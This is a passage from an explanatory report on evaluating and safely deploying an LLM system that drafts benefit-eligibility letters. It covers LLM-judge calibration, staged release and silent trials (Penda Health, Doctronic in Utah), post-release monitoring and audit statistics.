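Expert grades are expensive, so the agency will be tempted to keep using the same 300 after it changes the system. Lee and colleagues identify one situation in which this is sound. Suppose the share of wrong drafts rises to 12%, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will flag 12.4% of the new drafts, and correcting for sensitivity and specificity will give the right answer, 12%. Prediction-powered inference with the old grades gives 10.4%, and its tuned version gives 7.4%, because both rely on a relationship between flags and errors that has changed.

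Fiedler's results show that this advantage is fragile, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity often depend on which model's answers it is grading. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with calibration data from only one of them, one comparison gave a confidently negative difference although the true difference was positive. In simulations with a weak judge, correcting with shared calibration data could give less accurate results than using the judge's raw grades.

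A small change in writing style could cause this problem for the agency. Suppose a new prompt reduces the true error rate from 4% to 3% but also produces longer letters, which the judge wrongly flags more often, so its specificity drops to 96%. The judge will flag 6.4% of the new drafts. Correcting that rate with the old calibration set gives 4.5%, and the agency will wrongly conclude that the new prompt is worse. Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each system before trusting a shared correction. The agency then needs expert grades for each version, which brings back most of the expert grading that the judge was meant to save.

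### Panels of judges

Using several judges can compensate for the weaknesses of one, but the gain depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation ρ, averaging k judges reduces chance error as much as averaging k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. When ρ is 0.5, seven judges reduce chance error as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and adding more can never match more than two independent judges.

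Expert grades let an organisation measure each judge's tendencies. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that keeping only the best judges can make the panel's results worse. Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four sets of paired answers, aiming for a well-calibrated probability that one answer was better. On all four sets, the whole panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges. On one set, the standard measure of error was 0.006 for the whole panel and 0.013 for the top five.

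Weak judges can help because their disagreement shows which items are difficult, and because a consistent bias is informative. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, if we know to reverse its verdicts. Li's mathematical account assumes independent errors, but the experimental result held up after Li removed near-duplicate judges from the same model families. The method needed many labels, since calibration used half of each set, from about 175 to nearly 1,500 pairs.

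When labels are scarce, the method of combining the judges' verdicts also matters. The most flexible method is a table that records, for every possible pattern of verdicts, how often drafts with that pattern are wrong. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns, and the agency has only 12 known errors to spread among them. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared this method with simpler ones, such as a weighted average of the verdicts, on four sets of test items and five amounts of labelled data. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In an artificial test where the answer depended on a combination of six verdicts, the table did better once there were enough labels to fill it.

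Zhu and colleagues also count the labels used to choose a panel. The agency might try twenty combinations of judges and prompts on its 300 drafts and keep the best. Some of that combination's apparent sensitivity would be luck, so the agency would need other graded drafts to measure it fairly. Its 12 errors are hardly enough to split between choosing a panel and testing it, so the agency would probably do better to pick one or two judges from different model families in advance and combine their grades simply.

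### What judges find hard

The example judge is good, with a J of about 0.8. Whether the agency could find one as good depends on the task, and the hardest tasks are those where nobody can check the judge's answers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote proposals in answer to research questions, and four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only pairs of proposals for which the researchers held their preference with strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

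Discussion and filtering for confidence raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, and requiring a clear gap in scores raised it to 77% for the final 92 pairs. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tasks.

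With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 did better, reaching 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one addresses it. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had made a serious effort, since the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had no web search and wrote little before answering. Longer deliberation might raise both scores.

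General progress in AI doesn't guarantee better judges for such questions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing a model needs to match an expert's result on eight AI research tasks, where the quality of the model's experiments shows up in measured results. By that measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Developers can train a model on tasks whose outcomes they can score, but they have less to train on where the only standard is what experts think.

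The agency's drafts raise both kinds of question. Anyone can look up the answer to "Does the letter state the deadline in section 12?", and a judge will probably do well on it. "Is this a reasonable reading of the household clause?" is closer to *TASTE*, and the agency should assume its judge is not much better than guessing on such questions until expert grades show otherwise. It should also calculate sensitivity separately for each kind, since a good overall figure could come entirely from the easy questions.

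*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge, some of which belong in the agency's assurance case. They cover the model's version, the date of use and the prompt, what the grading criteria leave out, and whether anyone changed the criteria after seeing how the judge performed. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask what harm a wrong evaluation could cause, and they treat agreement with a reference score as only one part of showing that a judge's grades are valid.

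### Using the judge as a filter

A judge that adds little to an estimate can still improve the system. The agency could have the judge check every draft, withhold the 6% it flags, and leave those questions to caseworkers. The system would still answer 94% of questions, well above the agency's minimum of 70%.

Suppose 0.3% of all drafts contain a serious error and the judge catches five sixths of them. The serious error rate among the drafts that get through is then about 0.05%. Without the filter, a random sample of 598 drafts would be free of serious errors only 17% of the time, so the agency would probably fail the test even though its system meets the limit. With the filter, it would pass 73% of the time.

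The agency doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity for this, because its experts sample from the drafts the judge has passed and so test the system and filter together. If the judge is useless, the agency loses some drafts for no benefit, but its estimate isn't false as a result. The judge and the experts will still miss any misreadings they share. Because the judge becomes part of the system, the agency also needs a new sample whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

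## Shadow running and staged release

No claimant has yet depended on any of the drafts the agency has tested. Live cases show how the system handles the questions and people it will encounter in use, but each one could also harm somebody. A staged release limits the harm by starting with a few closely supervised cases, then adding cases and reducing supervision only when the evidence supports it.

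The agency might plan the stages below, which broadly resemble FDA's list of confirmation methods. The figures are invented.

| Stage | What the agency learns | Who is exposed to errors | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | How often drafts for live questions contain serious errors, and how quickly drafts arrive | Nobody, because caseworkers never see the drafts | No serious errors in 600 random drafts, group limits met, at least 70% of in-scope questions answered |
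| Every draft checked against the law before use (1,000 drafts) | What caseworkers change and which errors they catch | Claimants whose caseworker misses an error | Caseworkers catch at least three quarters of planted errors |
| Every letter checked within two working days after use (1,000 letters) | Whether letters are still right when caseworkers read drafts at ordinary speed | Claimants, until an expert corrects the letter | At most one serious error in the 1,000 letters |
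| Random sample checked after use | Whether the error rate holds as use grows | Claimants whose faulty letters fall outside the sample | Three months within the limits |
| Wider scope | How the system handles new topics or languages | Claimants with the new kinds of question | Each addition starts again with shadow running |

Suppose 0.5% of drafts contain a serious error. The second stage would then produce about five bad drafts, and caseworkers who catch three quarters of them would let one or two through. Full use would produce 50 bad drafts a month.

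Small stages also limit the damage from misreadings that the experts share with the model. If a court corrects a misreading that affects 2% of questions, the agency must trace about 20 claimants from a stage of 1,000 drafts, compared with 200 from each month of full use.

Checking letters after they are sent protects people only if somebody can still undo the error. A correction within two days does not help a claimant whose form was due the next morning. The agency should therefore keep checking drafts about imminent deadlines before they go out, whatever release stage the other drafts have reached.

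### What silent trials find

Medical researchers call shadow running a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for such trials in pathology, specifies a frozen system, which nobody changes during the trial. The live data come from the patients the system would serve. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that these data therefore reflect the true mix of cases, which older training data may not.

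A Toronto children's hospital ran a silent trial of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). On test images from the original collection, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of ranking a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial, its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

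The new patients were younger and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to 0.85. Because the researchers had used the first silent trial to find and fix the fault, they needed new cases to test the repair. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91.

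The agency could have a similar fault if, say, its live web form removed the line breaks from claimants' letters. Shadow running would expose this at no risk to claimants, though the system would still process their personal details.

But Kwong and colleagues could check each prediction against whether the child eventually had surgery, and the agency has no such outcome to check against. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of performance, but far fewer reported checking outputs against the truth established on site. Without some check on the answers, a silent trial shows only that the system runs. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, there are no formal guidelines for silent trials, but some of the review's authors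 are developing them and would like such trials to become mandatory.

Comparing drafts with the answers that caseworkers send is a check that takes little extra work. If the verdicts differ on 6% of the 8,000 questions that caseworkers answer in a month, there are 480 disagreements, each due to a mistake in one of the answers or an unsettled clause. Reviewing these disagreements is a good way to find faults, but it can't replace a random sample, because drafts that agree with the caseworker may share a misreading, and the 2,000 questions still in the queue have no caseworker's answer to compare with.

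A variant lets staff see the output after they have decided. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a trial in Singapore of a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, then asked the chatbot their questions and recorded whether its advice matched. This gives an early idea of how staff react, but they may learn from the answers, so their later decisions may no longer be fully independent of the system.

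### Completing the planned 600

The agency's experts have already reviewed 300 random drafts and found no serious errors, which puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at 1%. During shadow running they review 300 more, drawn at random from live questions, and again find none. That completes the planned 600 and brings the bound just under the 0.5% limit. The agency still has to allow for errors its reviewers miss and add the extra drafts for small groups.

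The two batches count as one sample of 600 only if they come from the same system. This may frustrate the agency's staff, who will want to correct the prompt or documents behind the 12 minor errors in the first 300 drafts. If they do, the experts have to start again from zero, which takes 100 hours instead of 50. Changes can also come from outside. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that model providers release new versions and that collections of documents change over time. The agency should therefore freeze the version of everything it can and log anything it can't.

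If the agency adds its model judge as a filter, it can lose fewer expert reviews than it would with other changes, because it can apply the filter to drafts its experts have already reviewed. The judge passed 282 of the first 300 drafts, so those reviews still count and only 18 are lost.

The mix of questions must stay similar too. If questions about eligibility made up 30% of the first batch and 50% of the second, and the higher share looks permanent, the agency would do better to draw a new sample from the new mix.

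### Stopping rules

Reviewing the drafts in two halves doesn't make it easier for a bad system to pass. The agency decided on 600 drafts beforehand, and at the halfway point the system could only fail or continue. A serious error in the first half would have ended the attempt and saved 50 hours of review. If 2% of drafts contain serious errors, the first one appears after 50 drafts on average.

A system exactly at the 0.5% limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 26% chance of passing at least once in six months if it is tested on a fresh sample every month.

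The agency can make more than one attempt if it makes each one harder to pass. It can keep the overall risk at 5% with two attempts at 2.5% each, which need 736 clean drafts apiece to pass, or five attempts at 1% each, which need 919 apiece. It has to choose the number of attempts before the first one begins.

Once caseworkers use the drafts, the agency also needs a rule for when to halt, to protect claimants. It might halt if experts find two or more serious errors in the first 100 drafts. This rule would halt a system with a true error rate of 3% about 80% of the time, and a system exactly at the limit 9% of the time. A halt does less harm than a mistaken release, so some false alarms are acceptable. Resuming after a halt should count as a new attempt.

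### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone through most of these stages with AI Consult. The tool uses an OpenAI model to comment on clinicians' notes and decisions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe its development in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The first version, from February 2024, commented only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess.

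By the rule of three, 99 clean cases put an upper bound of 3% on the rate of harmful recommendations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review in which a panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, or 7.8%. At that rate, a random sample of 99 would be clean about once in 3,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the audit's result. The tool or the cases may have changed, but the panel may also have judged more strictly than Penda's own staff. An agency that lets its project team decide whether a stage went well runs the same risk of lenient judgment.

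In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version of its tool, which runs automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before they continue. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half it ran in shadow mode, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and physicians rated 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29), so the absolute error rates are doubtful. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the same blinded raters judged both. Random assignment is therefore especially useful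 where there is no ground truth. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda began with an induction month. Observers in the clinics found that the tool had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once. Clinicians also ignored many red alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. After Penda sped up the tool and began coaching, the share fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. During induction, treatment errors fell by an estimated 4%, too small a reduction to distinguish from chance.

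Shadow running at full volume could have revealed the slow responses beforehand. It couldn't have revealed that clinicians would ignore good advice.

The next step was a trial that measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear difference in treatment failure, although experts again rated the notes of clinicians with the tool as better.

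The agency's letters can therefore improve in the experts' opinion without more claimants getting their money.

An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The trial had no rule for stopping early if the tool appeared to work, so this review did not give the tool an extra chance to succeed. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Later calculations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and those involved decided not to extend the trial. The researchers found no harm that they attributed to the tool, but caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

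### Prescription renewals in Utah

Under a 12-month agreement dating from January 2026, Utah is testing a system from the AI company Doctronic that questions patients and renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The system may eventually renew them before any doctor has looked at the case. It isn't allowed to handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment. State and federal laws don't allow AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

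Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that in Doctronic's own earlier study, the system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%. Renewing a long-standing prescription is a related but different task, which is a reason to begin with close supervision.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, clinicians review renewals soon after the system issues them. In phase three, they review random samples. The system must show "consistent safety" before it leaves phase one, but the letter gives no figure for this.

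Published accounts of Doctronic's Utah pilot differ on the size of the phases and the share of decisions reviewed. Healthesystems gives 250 patients for phase one and the next 1,000 for phase two, with a review of every decision. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two.

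Even if physicians found nothing unsafe in 250 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If 1% of renewals are unsafe, a full review of the next 1,000 would cover about ten unsafe renewals, while a 10% sample would contain none 37% of the time.

Results from the first five months are mildly encouraging. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Counting both reviews, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because no one rechecked renewals that the first physician had approved. When the system declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

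All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. A doctor's agreement with the system is also weak evidence when the doctor already knows what it recommended. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits, since most measures of these were due in later phases. The state may therefore have to decide on phase two, which exposes patients to more risk, before it knows how they benefit.

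On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused, arguing that a physician was reviewing every refill, so care was already up to standard. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't cover the later phases, when a physician reviews refills afterwards or not at all.

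The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) mainly objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. Utah has since set up a joint working group with the board. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one.

### How early stages mislead

Early users of a system often differ from later ones. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of a language model inside a hospital's records system, cites research showing that clinicians' acceptance of such tools varies with their role, their specialty and how well the tool fits their work. If the agency asks for volunteers, it will probably get caseworkers who like technology and know the law well, and who may catch errors their colleagues would miss. Choosing caseworkers at random within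 each office, as Penda did with its clinicians, avoids this. Claimants can also be unrepresentative if only those who write online in English reach the system.

A longer stage creates a different problem, because reviewers may come to trust the drafts and start to skim them. If 0.5% of drafts contain a serious error, a caseworker who reads 20 drafts a day will see one about every ten working days on average. Reviewers also get less practice at finding errors as the system improves.

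Evidence from Penda suggests that people are poor at telling which advice to trust. Of the 115 harmful recommendations in the 2024 records, 67 appeared in the final notes. Yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all the visits reviewed, so they were not accepting everything. In the later trial, experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases. The experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

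The agency can detect caseworkers' growing trust in the drafts by continuing to plant errors and tracking the share they catch each month, with software that stops the planted letters from going out. It can't rely on the share of drafts that caseworkers accept, because that also rises when the drafts improve. Suppose 50 of 10,000 drafts a month contain serious errors. If the share that caseworkers catch falls from 75% to 40%, the number of bad letters sent rises from about 12 to 30 a month, even though the model is no worse.

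Pressure to launch can undermine even a well-designed stage. A gate set at "the first 250 patients" opens when the count reaches 250, whatever the results, unless someone adds a safety condition. A fixed end date has a similar effect. Utah's agreement had five months left when the pilot was still in phase one. The state has not rushed so far, but rushing through the other two phases would leave little time to learn from either.

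Doctronic has commercial reasons to move on. It hopes to add more drugs and has talked to regulators in Arizona. One of its chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given how often physicians had found it too cautious. This may well be sensible, but the tuned system would be a new one, so the phase-one reviews would no longer fully apply to it. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes the board's allegation that financial motives had already overridden patient safety. The state replied that it has no interest in any company's finances.

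Even without investors, a public agency may face pressure to launch because a minister has announced a date. Its rules already require it to wait if grading is unfinished. The agency is more likely to follow those rules if the person who approves each stage of the release has no stake in the launch.

### Whether early users are test subjects

People in the early stages of a release take on risks for the benefit of those who come later, perhaps without having agreed to. This concern is weakest in shadow running, where the outputs reach nobody. The research office at Singapore General Hospital decided that the PEACH trial didn't need ethics approval because it counted as quality assessment. But people may still care how an organisation uses their information. Kwong and colleagues found gaps in patients' knowledge of how the hospital would use the kidney model in their care.

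The two Penda studies tested nearly the same tool within months of each other but handled consent differently. For the first, an ethics committee required only Penda's general consent form, because the research didn't change the care patients would have received during the rollout. That is a fair point about the research, but it leaves open whether patients should have had a say in the rollout. For the later trial, the researchers asked each patient for written consent, and 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined.

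Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients must acknowledge a notice that they are dealing with generative AI before they use the system. The notice also covers how the company will use their data and where they can complain. The agreement preserves their right to sue Doctronic for harm. Patients who dislike these terms can ask a doctor to renew the prescription instead, but someone claiming the agency's benefit cannot get it elsewhere.

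Defenders of staged release reply that waiting also harms people. In the invented example, 260 claimants a month come to harm without the model. A stronger reply is that releasing the system to everyone at once would be the same experiment on more people, with less chance of learning from it.

Neither reply gives claimants a reason to accept being in the first group without being told. The agency could tell them that a model helped draft the answer, and let them ask for one written by a caseworker without losing their place in the queue. If only about 3% did so, as in Nairobi, the agency would lose little evidence. It should also promise to compensate claimants for any money they lose because of a draft, and to reopen any deadline they miss because of one. If the law doesn't let it reopen certain deadlines, it should leave questions about them out of the early stages.

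## Monitoring after release and what it can prove

After caseworkers give the drafts an ordinary reading and use them, nobody looks at most of the letters again. The agency learns of errors only if somebody reports them or it pays experts to review the letters.

### Signals that arrive without labels

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Errors that claimants notice and object to | Claimants who believe a wrong answer, and errors in their favour |
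| Caseworkers' corrections | Faults that show on an ordinary reading | Misreadings that the caseworker shares |
| Overrides, when a caseworker discards the draft | Drafts that staff distrust | Bad drafts that staff trust |
| Escalations to a specialist | Questions that somebody recognises as hard | Confident mistakes |
| Appeals | Decisions that somebody contested | People who never claimed |
| Drift in inputs | New topics, new languages, a changed mix of questions | Errors on familiar questions, and changes in the law |
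| Sampled audits | Any error that the experts recognise | Rare errors, and misreadings that the experts share |

The error most likely to escape all of these checks except the audit is a clear, polite letter telling an eligible person that they don't qualify. The person has no reason to complain, the caseworker saw nothing to correct, and there is no decision to appeal because the person never applied. When an audit finds such a letter, the agency can ask the person whether they had suspected a mistake. After a few dozen of these conversations, it would have a rough idea of how many errors its complaints line misses.

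Overrides are hard to interpret even when there are many of them. Clinicians in Nairobi often disregarded valid alerts, so a high override rate may reflect the staff more than the system.

Software can easily measure drift in incoming questions by comparing this week's with those from shadow running by topic, language and length. But the right answer can change while the questions stay the same. The September 2026 ruling on SNAP and non-citizens changed some answers, and no statistic about incoming questions would have shown it, so the agency needs a person who reads the rulings.

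The FDA's discussion paper has similar options for medical devices. They include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples, and watching for drift, according to a law firm's advisory, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). RAPS reported that the FDA's outside advisers had earlier suggested reviewing chat transcripts periodically, reporting errors to the manufacturer, and keeping a central database of errors. A shared database would be especially useful for rare errors, because ten agencies that each see one odd letter may not realise they have the same problem.

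Innolitics notes that FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. The agency's model judge could do this, but only for large changes. If the share of drafts with errors of any kind rose from 4% to 7%, the share that the judge flags would rise from 6% to about 8.4%. That rise would be noticeable within a week, because chance alone moves the weekly figure by about half a point. If serious errors doubled from 0.5% to 1% of drafts, the flagged share would rise by only about 0.4 points, even if the judge caught serious errors as well as it catches the others.

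### How long an audit takes to notice a problem

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agency's experts audit 100 random drafts a week, which takes about 17 hours. They grade each draft as the system wrote it, so the result is comparable with the 0.5% limit. Now suppose the rate of serious errors rises to 1%. The chance that the audit finds no serious errors is 37% after one week (0.99¹⁰⁰), 13% after two weeks and 5% after three. The agency needs about three weeks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. By then the system has produced some 7,000 drafts, about 70 of them seriously wrong.

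A fault that causes more errors is found sooner but does about as much damage first. At an error rate of 5%, experts have the same 95% chance of finding the fault after auditing 59 drafts, which takes a little over half a week. In that time the system writes about 1,400 drafts, of which about 70 are seriously wrong. Whatever the error rate, the number of bad drafts written by then is roughly 3 divided by the share that experts audit, here 4.3%, so the agency has to double that share to halve the damage.

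These figures assume that experts catch every serious error and grade the drafts immediately. If they miss a fifth of serious errors, the number of bad drafts rises from 70 to nearly 90. Each week of delay in grading adds another 23.

Seeing one serious error doesn't prove that anything has changed, because a system within its limit makes some too. This table gives the chance that three weeks of audits, or 300 drafts, would set off two possible alarms:

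| Alarm | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one serious error | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| At least two serious errors | 4% | 44% | 80% |

If the system makes one serious error, the agency might search recent drafts on the same clause, and halt the system only after two serious errors within three weeks. Halting at the first error would often stop a good system.

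The agency can detect some faults much faster by auditing the kinds of drafts where it expects them. Suppose all the new errors concern the household clause, which comes up in 5% of questions. One in five drafts on that clause is then seriously wrong, and auditing 14 of them gives a 95% chance of finding an error. A random sample of 100 drafts would include only about five on that clause. But the agency has to guess the right clause, so most of the audit should stay random.

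### When outcomes arrive late

The outcomes of some drafts become known months after release, when the agency pays or refuses a claim or an appeal body overturns a refusal. Staff can match these decisions to the original drafts and use them as labels. They can also ask the current system the old questions, which now have settled answers.

The draft may have influenced the outcome. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether they qualify. Of these, 9,000 receive a draft that says "yes" and 1,000 receive one that says "no", but 50 of those 1,000 are eligible, so the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%. Everyone who got a "yes" applies, and so do 10% of those who got a "no", including 5 of the 50. The agency ends up with 9,100 decided claims, of which 5 reveal a serious error, for an apparent rate of about 0.05%. The other 45 eligible people never applied, so no outcome will reveal the errors in their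 letters.

If the agency knew that 10% of people apply despite a "no", it could multiply the 5 errors by ten to recover the 50. This works only if wrongly discouraged people are as likely to persist as rightly discouraged ones. They may be more likely to persist, because some know their case is good, or less likely, because they find government letters hard to understand.

A better remedy is to phone a random 100 of the 1,000 people who got a "no" and work out their eligibility in full. If 5% of those answers were wrong, the callers should find about five eligible people, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. The calls would still rely on the experts' reading of the law, but they would cover the cases where ordinary signals are weakest.

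An outcome can also match a draft because the draft influenced it. An official who has read "you appear to be eligible" may approve a doubtful claim because of it, and the approval then looks like independent confirmation. Whoever decides the claim should therefore not see the draft.

The agency could also let caseworkers answer a random 5% of questions without the model and compare what happens to the two groups of claimants. If 60% of the people who ask questions normally receive the benefit, six months of this comparison would probably reveal a fall of three percentage points. It wouldn't reveal a fall of half a point, so it can check for broad harm but can't test the 0.5% limit.

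Labels that arrive late also describe an old system. An appeal ruling in month nine may concern a draft from month one, and by then the agency may have changed the prompt, the documents and the model. The ruling still settles what the clause means, which is probably its main value.

### What a clean record is worth

If none of these signals shows a serious error for months, that record justifies only limited confidence in the system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. For that observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half, however long the first was.

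The same thing happens when one counts cases. A uniform prior treats every failure rate p from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. After n cases without a failure, the probability that the next m are also failure-free is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is just over one half. After 600 clean drafts, there is about an even chance that the next 600 will all be clean, and a 6% chance that the next 10,000 will be.

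The agency needs a serious-error rate below 0.5%, not 10,000 clean drafts. With the same prior and the same 600 drafts, the probability that the rate is below 0.5% is 95%. This is compatible with the earlier result because a system with an error rate of 0.1% is well within the limit but still quite likely to make a serious error in its next 600 drafts.

The even chance is a much bigger problem for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a typical requirement for such systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. One copy of a system that just meets this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

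An agency with a limit of 1 in 200 is far from this region, but it might also fear a much worse error that should occur at most once in 100,000 drafts. To show that the error is that rare, it would need about 300,000 clean reviews, or 50,000 hours of expert time. No audit could support that claim, so the agency would need a design that rules the error out.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and on the evidence one can collect. They reject the common later reading of the 1993 paper, that the limit is fixed. They also observe that faster computers have made very long tests practical, so other doubts become more important, such as whether the test oracle (whatever decides if an output was right) is trustworthy. The agency is an extreme case because it can produce drafts at almost no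 cost, and its oracle is a few people who learned a new law from the same guidance.

All these calculations count cases that somebody has checked. A month in which 10,000 drafts drew no complaint is weaker evidence, because errors can go unreported. If one serious error in twenty leads to a complaint, the month provides about as much evidence as 500 clean reviews, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6%. If the errors are of a kind that nobody notices, the absence of complaints provides no evidence about the error rate. The agency needs an audit to tell which is the case.

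### Conservative Bayesian arguments

A uniform prior is also a strange description of what the agency believes, since it treats an error rate above 50% as just as likely as one below 50%. The agency could base its prior on earlier evidence instead, but hardly anyone can honestly specify a whole probability distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The method then finds which of the priors that fit this belief gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

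Suppose the agency's assessor has confidence θ that the rate of serious errors is at most 0.1%, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most 0.5%. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly 0.1%, the worst rate that the belief allows, and everything else just above 0.5%, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean reviews, the confidence is at least:

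θ × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.995ⁿ)

| Confidence at the start that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence in the 0.5% limit after 600 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 187 |
| 50% | 92% | 734 |
| 20% | 74% | 1,080 |

The starting belief matters a great deal, so the assurance case has to justify it. The belief could be based on the synthetic tests or on a similar system's record with an older benefit, but not on the 600 reviews, because the assessor would then count them twice.

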